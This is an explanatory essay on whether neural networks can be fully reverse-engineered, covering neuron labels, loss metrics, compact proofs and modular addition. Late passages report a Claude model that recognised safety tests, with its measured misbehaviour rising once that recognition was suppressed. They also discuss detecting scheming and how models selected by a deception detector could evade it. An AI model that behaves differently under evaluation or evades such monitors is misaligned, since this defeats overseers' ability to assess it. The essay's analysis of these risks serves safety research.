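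Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, reached conclusions closer to Goodfire's in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, but they studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps to produce "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, though the automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This supports interpreting what a neuron does on a particular prompt, but it doesn't show that each neuron has one job overall, because a neuron could do unrelated jobs at different times.

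All of these results depend on which text the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this point about both Goodfire publications. One of the original reasons for reverse-engineering models was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tried, and a neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may do something else in those situations. A description could also miss a rare mode, like the one for tornadoes, if the text used didn't trigger it.

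### Whether the whole is easier than a part

Cammarata argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care most about. He compares the task to a crossword, because a correct explanation of one neuron limits what the neurons connected to it can mean. As researchers explain more neurons, the remaining ones require less guesswork. Larger models should help too, because their neurons are more specialised and easier to recognise.

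On this view, it is a mistake to start with a concept such as deception and search for it in an otherwise unexplained model. The model may divide the behaviour into smaller parts that people have no words for. Someone with a map of the whole network could find those parts and see how they contribute. Cammarata suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls the suggestion highly speculative.

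If he is right, the argument from scale fails, because the work would get easier as it went on instead of growing in proportion to the number of circuits. The published percentages can't show whether explaining a million neurons makes the next one easier, because they score each neuron separately. A direct test would hide the labels of some neurons and measure how much better people or AI agents could work them out when given the labels of neighbouring neurons.

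The interference study gives a reason to doubt that neurons can be interpreted from their connections, because some of those connections may not be genuine. Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million neurons share a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, so many of the virtual weights between them must be side effects of that sharing, even if every neuron has one clear meaning. The largest weights would sometimes mislead anyone who used them to work out what a neuron means. Tracing which neurons affect each other on real prompts avoids some of these false connections, but it brings back the need to choose prompts.

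### Labels and the computation behind them

A label describes when a neuron fires or what it writes, but an account of the computation also has to explain how the neurons combine to produce an answer. For example, the researchers split the one-layer model's prediction of "E" into three parts, contributed by the current token and its position, the attention heads, and the MLP. The top-scoring tokens in the three parts were " Mrs", "ely" and "ATION". "E" did not rank first in any part, but it was the only token that scored fairly highly in all three. Someone with a perfect label for each part's top token would still have predicted the wrong one.

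Nanda's other objection is about such combinations. He worries that even if researchers understand some of what a neuron does, they will find it hard to guarantee that the picture is complete. In Hindustan Times, he gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Both labels could be accurate without leading anyone to suspect the plan. Qwen3-32B's neurons form about 1.3 trillion pairs, so researchers can't examine every pair either.

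The problem is milder when models recall facts. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented things related to the fact, so a reader could follow what was happening, but no single neuron contained the fact itself.

Labels can still be useful without a full account of the computation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons chosen for their meaning detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training.

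Neuron labels also leave out attention heads. Goodfire's percentages cover MLP neurons, while the IOI circuit consists entirely of attention heads. Even a fully accurate label for every MLP neuron in GPT-2 small would therefore not describe any of the circuit's 26 heads or explain how the model selects which name to copy.

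## What complete mechanistic understanding would require

Researchers who talk about fully understanding a network can mean very different things. Roughly from the weakest standard to the strongest, they may want an explanation that

1. labels every part of the network correctly,
2. can replace the network's activations without raising its loss,
3. predicts what the network does on new kinds of input,
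4. makes it possible to prove how well the network performs with less computation than testing every input would take,
5. or lets someone write the network by hand.

No explanation of a large language model fully meets any of these standards. The explanations that come closest are of single-layer networks, most of them trained on one toy task.

### Labels for every part

Neuron labels like Goodfire's fall short of the first standard because they leave out attention heads. A label can also score well and be wrong. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well because it covers every case where the feature activates, but it also predicts activations wherever else "stop" appears. According to the paper, this problem gets worse as dictionaries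 grow and their features become more specific.

The nearest thing to a complete set of labels is for a transformer with one layer of attention heads and no MLP, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues analysed in a 2021 paper for Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. In a model this simple, a researcher can rewrite all the weights in terms of tokens. Each head has two large tables. One shows how strongly each token attends to each possible earlier token, and the other shows how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. Together, they describe three-token patterns called skip-trigrams. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", the score of "mind" goes up.

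"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" says that whether we fully understand one-layer models depends on what "fully understand" means. It compares understanding such a model to understanding a giant linear regression, or what it means to query a large database. No "algorithmic mystery" remains, but the model contains far too much for anyone to hold in their head. Each attention head is described by two tables. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so a model with 12 heads has about 60 billion.

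Even this account needed a correction. A list of skip-trigrams treats the effect of each earlier token separately, but a head that attends more to one token has to attend less to the others. Suppose that a model has to predict the fourth letter of a string. The first letter is A or B, the second is C or D, and the third is always Q. The answer is T after ACQ and BDQ, and F after ADQ and BCQ. No single earlier letter makes either answer more likely, so skip-trigrams can't solve the task. A one-layer model can do it with two heads:

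- The first head attends to B if there is one. Otherwise it attends to the second letter, and raises the score of T for C and of F for D.
- The second head attends to A if there is one. Otherwise it attends to the second letter, and raises the score of F for C and of T for D.

Every entry in the tables is still correct, but a reader also has to know how the entries compete.

### Loss recovered

The second standard tests an explanation by substituting it for part of the model and measuring the damage. Researchers usually compare this damage with that from an ablation:

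loss recovered = (loss after ablation − loss with the explanation) / (loss after ablation − original loss)

Suppose that a model has a loss of 2.00 nats. Setting its residual stream to zero at one layer raises the loss to 12.00, and replacing the stream with a dictionary's reconstruction raises it to 2.18. The loss recovered is then

(12.00 − 2.18) / (12.00 − 2.00) = 98.2 per cent

This score looks excellent mainly because the baseline is so bad. A model whose residual stream has been wiped can barely predict anything. If a milder ablation had raised the loss only to 3.00, the same reconstruction would have scored 82 per cent.

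A rise of 0.18 nats is also worse than it sounds, because loss falls very slowly as developers spend more computing power on training. If loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05, a model with a loss of 2.18 would need only (2.00/2.18)^20, or 18 per cent, of the computing power needed to reach a loss of 2.00. An explanation that recovers 98.2 per cent of the loss would therefore perform only as well as a model trained with less than a fifth of the computing power.

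Those losses are invented, but the two measures differed even more for GPT-4. OpenAI's dictionary replaced activations at only one layer, five-sixths of the way through the model. This reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, yet by the usual measure the dictionary recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss. Gao and colleagues think the comparison with computing power is more natural to report.

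Larger dictionaries may not close the gap. Reconstruction error fell predictably as the dictionaries grew, but a curve that levelled off above zero fitted the results much better than one that fell to zero. Larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

Recovering all of the loss wouldn't be enough either, since an exact copy of a model would do that without explaining how the model works. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly, using one entry for each, without revealing any structure.

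Leo Gao, lead author of that study and of OpenAI's work on sparse transformers, discusses stricter tests in his 2025 essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. One test replaces activations with values simulated from the written explanations of the features, so a reconstruction that nobody can put into words doesn't count. Another, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with their values on other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the model's behaviour shouldn't change. Gao writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics his field can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Goodfire's later simulation test covered only one neuron at a time.

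### Predictions on new kinds of input

An explanation may fit the data it was built from and still fail elsewhere. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model. The sentences that most strongly activated a certain neuron seemed to share a clear theme, but on a different collection of text, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences.

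Predictions are more convincing when they come from the mechanism. The one-layer models provide a neat case. A head stores where to attend and what to output in separate tables, so its effect on three tokens is roughly a product of two functions:

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c)

Here a is the earlier token, b the current token and c the next token. If a head raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", the formula implies that it must also raise the score of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found many such errors by reading the tables. The errors are hard to explain from the model's outputs alone, but they follow directly from how a head works.

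The predictions about repeating "Mary" in IOI sentences and about long nested lists were successes of the same kind. In both cases, though, researchers chose a change whose effect they could predict from their account. This is a much smaller achievement than predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs.

### Proofs that are shorter than brute force

The fourth standard requires a guarantee of how accurate a network is. The simplest way to prove this would be to run the network on every possible input, but GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^70 different prompts of 15 tokens. A proof about a language model therefore has to rely on some knowledge of how the model works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on a task small enough that they could compare such proofs with brute force.

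In one study, researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each model had one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and the average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, almost regardless of the number in the last position. Given 3, 17, 50 and 8, the head attends almost entirely to 50 and outputs it.

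A proof here is a calculation on the model's weights, plus a mathematical argument that the result can't exceed the model's true accuracy. Its length is the amount of computation it takes. Brute force gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation, while an empty proof takes none and guarantees only that the accuracy is at least zero.

The first substantial reduction in the number of cases to check is possible because an attention head outputs a weighted average. For the input 3, 17, 50, 8, consider the simpler inputs that keep the largest number and the last one and contain at most one other number, such as 3, 3, 50, 8 and 17, 17, 50, 8. If the model gets all of these right, it must get the original input right too. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, so this is called the cubic proof.

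Shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. They can treat attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to, which makes many cases identical. But this is only approximately true, so a proof has to assume that whatever the approximation leaves out takes the most damaging values possible, whereas ordinary ablation replaces it with an average.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
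|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without the rearrangement below | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The last column counts how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure were correct. Proofs that used more understanding were shorter and left fewer numbers to measure, but they gave weaker guarantees. The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 weakens the guarantee by a further 25 points.

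Better understanding can also strengthen a guarantee without lengthening the proof. Suppose a proof needs the lowest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Finding the lowest value of each term separately takes little computation, but it lets y take different values in the two terms, which can't happen in the model. If g depends mainly on y, the proof can move the average of g over z into the first term. Most of the effect of y is then in one place, so the bound is much tighter. This rearrangement raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent. It worked only because the researchers knew which parts of the model vary with which inputs. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees also tended to be tighter for models that fitted the simplified account of attention more closely.

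Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of small errors as a major obstacle. They tried simplifying each of the matrices that determine attention separately. Each simplification introduced only a small error, and in the real model these errors mostly don't build up when the matrices are multiplied. But the researchers knew of no structural reason for this, so they had to assume in their proof that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large to give a useful guarantee. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, the problem would be far worse in a model with dozens of layers. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for arguments about what typically happens instead of guarantees about the worst case.

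*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade any mechanistic explanation, because more accurate and simpler explanations score higher. But Gross and colleagues say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight about the models, which so far limits the method's value as a research tool.

### Modular addition

The trained transformer that researchers have come closest to being able to write by hand is probably one that does modular addition. This works like adding hours on a clock. If the clock has 113 hours, 100 + 50 is 37, because the count starts again after 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The model had four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and, going by the published dimensions, about 227,000 parameters.

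The network soon memorised the sums it was trained on but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm the network had learned:

1. Turn each input number n into cos(wn) and sin(wn), which places it on a circle. The frequency w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and the network uses several frequencies at once.
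2. Combine the two inputs a and b using trigonometric identities, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, compute cos(w(a + b − c)) and add up the results for all the frequencies. The answer with the highest total wins.

For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, and a + b − c is 113. At every frequency this is a whole number of turns around the circle, so each cosine has its maximum of 1.

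The network needs several frequencies because a single frequency can't clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. In the main experiment, it used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With k = 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With all five weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores only about 1.4.

Several tests support this account. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. The matrix that converts neuron activations into scores consists almost entirely of the ten waves the account predicts, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The remainder has less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size.

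The researchers replaced the network's output scores with the formula in step 3, after fitting one coefficient for each frequency. The loss on unseen sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the parts of the output that the formula left out had been making the predictions worse overall. The formula did the task better than the network it explained, and no dictionary for a large language model comes close to that.

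The account still doesn't completely describe the weights. The formula explains 95 per cent of the variation in the scores, and most but not all neurons fit the expected pattern. Someone who followed the three steps could write a network that adds in this way, but it would be cleaner than the one training produced.

Knowing a network's task isn't enough to identify its algorithm either. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that transformers trained on modular addition use either an algorithm called Clock, which resembles reading a clock, or an unfamiliar one called Pizza. A researcher has to look inside each network to find out which one it uses.

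Understanding the algorithm also helped explain how the network learned it. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the five frequencies contributed throughout training. The circuit for addition formed gradually while accuracy on unseen sums was still low. Accuracy jumped suddenly only later, as training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes later work by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. They used this account to predict two new phenomena, which they then confirmed. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general rule returns to memorising when trained further on too little data.

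Modular addition is an unusually favourable case because it has a short, exact solution that mathematicians already knew. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the Fourier method the algorithm uses is elegant but specific to this task. Much of what a language model learns has no such formula. Small size doesn't guarantee that a model will be understood either. A January 2026 post is titled *AlgZoo: uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters*.

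### Showing that a mechanism is absent

Finding one example is enough to show that a model contains a certain mechanism, but showing that it contains no such mechanism requires ruling it out everywhere in the model and on every input. Safety questions, such as whether anything in a model would make it deceive its developers, often require showing that a mechanism is absent.

A commenter on Gao's essay argues that this makes full understanding unattainable, even for someone who only wants to answer one question at a time. That person could look up the relevant part of the model for each question without remembering the rest, but to be certain of an answer, they would have to show that no structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which requires knowing about the whole model. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are a mild example, since Wang and colleagues noticed them only after removing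 the main ones.

An explanation can score high on loss recovered and still omit a rare, harmful mechanism. Suppose the mechanism operates on one token in ten million, and omitting it raises the loss on that token by 10 nats. The average loss rises by only 0.000001 nats, which no one would notice. A compact proof avoids this problem because its guarantee is based on the worst case for everything unexplained. For the same reason, the guarantee becomes useless once much of the model is unexplained.

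### The cost of searching

GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, so nobody can find the best circuit by trying them all. Complexity theory studies whether any method could avoid most of that work. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) analysed many versions of the problem for multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks than transformers. They proved that many of these versions are intractable, some even when an approximate answer is good enough. Some more modest questions about circuits can be answered efficiently.

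These worst-case results rule out an efficient method that works on every possible network, but trained networks may be easier than the hardest ones, just as many practical scheduling problems are easier than the worst case. The results also mean that a fast search such as ACDC has no general guarantee of finding the smallest or best circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites this work, pursues automated searches with provable guarantees.

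### An explanation as long as the model

A file of weights doesn't amount to an understanding of a network, so an explanation has to do more than repeat the same information in another form. In one sense, researchers already have complete information about every network they train. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) points out that they know every connection, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and all the training data. Neuroscientists have nothing like this for a brain.

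One response is that an explanation must be short. The same paper gives the example of an artificial network of 5,000 neurons whose activity stays within six dimensions, so six numbers rather than 5,000 describe its state at any moment. But a language model may have no comparably short description. Lillicrap and Kording, in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), suggest that the short program defining a network and its training is far easier to understand than the millions of weights that result.

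Hendrycks and Hiscott turn this into an argument against mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and they think researchers are hoping for an explanation that a person can keep in short-term memory, perhaps a paragraph. If one existed, they argue, developers could probably have built a much simpler model instead. Modular addition fits this argument well, because the network has a short explanation and a programmer could replace all 227,000 parameters with one line of code.

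A long explanation can still be useful. Nobody can hold an operating system's source code in their head, yet engineers can find and understand the part that matters for a given problem. They can do this because programmers divide software into parts with limited, documented connections. Trained networks have no such documentation, and parts that look unrelated can share weights, compensate for one another or cancel each other out. The length of an explanation may therefore matter less than whether people can understand one part correctly without reading the rest.

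### Whether completeness should be the aim

Gao defends complete understanding as a long-term goal. He compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a little information with each attempt and can leave a misleading overall picture. A proper debugger lets the programmer see many mistaken assumptions at once. He thinks complete understanding would matter most when a model's behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether it is scheming against its developers. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, so a safety method that works for reasons nobody understands could stop working without warning.

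As evidence of progress, Gao compares the IOI circuit with those in OpenAI's sparse transformers. The IOI circuit's 26 heads have 64 channels each, or about 1,660 channels, and the account doesn't try to explain the MLPs. The sparse circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because OpenAI trained the sparse models to be readable. Randomly chosen neurons and connections in those models are also much harder to interpret than the ones in the published circuits. His next target is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. He hopes it would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2, but he admits that full understanding might be impossible.

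The commenter who raised the problem of hidden structure also considers a more modest goal, where explanations only need to be much more reliable than those from simpler methods. They used to be more optimistic about this, but now think that self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make it hard in practice. They also doubt that this goal still counts as ambitious. They still want researchers to continue this work, partly because it is more likely to apply to future systems.

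Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, has moved away from complete reverse-engineering. His team at Google DeepMind explains why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on practical tasks that stand in for those problems. The team uses the simplest method that works, even if it reveals little about the mechanism.

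Its main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They didn't need to know how the model recognises a test. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple intervention.

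The team also draws on its own experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 reducing their reconstruction error, but couldn't say how low the error had to be or what a given improvement would make possible. It learned more from practical tests. One test showed that the team was largely wrong to predict that classifiers based on a few dictionary features would handle unfamiliar data better than other classifiers. The team still values dictionaries for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

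This is a good argument against measuring success by reconstruction error, but a weaker one against understanding. The team itself notes that the direction subtracted from Claude might contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doesn't believe this happened, but knowing what the direction does inside the model would be one way to find out.

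Other critics object to how the team chooses research. One commenter doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and thinks that considering only plans likely to work within ten years steers researchers away from discoveries like theirs. The team concedes this might be true and wants part of the field to keep doing basic science, but it believes too many researchers already follow their curiosity. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the two goals can't coexist so easily, because methods that look inside a model take extra work and reviewers compare their results with those of simpler methods that don't look inside. The research that survives is then whatever did well in that comparison, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

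Simple methods may also stop working once developers rely on them. If developers choose or train models partly by whether a detector finds signs of deception, they will favour models whose deception the detector misses. A commenter on Gao's essay argues that deeper understanding could be harder to evade and could help developers fix the cause of a problem instead of its visible signs, but nobody has yet shown this for a large model.

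In their article for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the mechanistic approach more thoroughly. They regard language models as complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to monitor and control properties such as honesty. They also say the practical returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" despite more than a decade of work.

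*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes that record. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of interpreting image networks to design a classifier that was the best of its time. The discovery of induction heads later led to improvements in state space models, an alternative to transformers. These benefits are real, but they all came from partial understanding, so they support Nanda's position at least as much as Gao's.

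Hendrycks and Hiscott's best argument is that a short explanation keeps the main patterns and drops the exceptions, while systems often become dangerous in unusual situations. But their own approach has the same weakness, since a pattern that represents honesty across many neurons is also a summary. Nanda's team suspects that networks combine some clear structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that nearly all the progress so far has been on the clear part. The team is willing to leave the messy part unexplained if researchers can limit the harm it could do. Gao's programme would have to explain that part too, and no one has done that for any language model.
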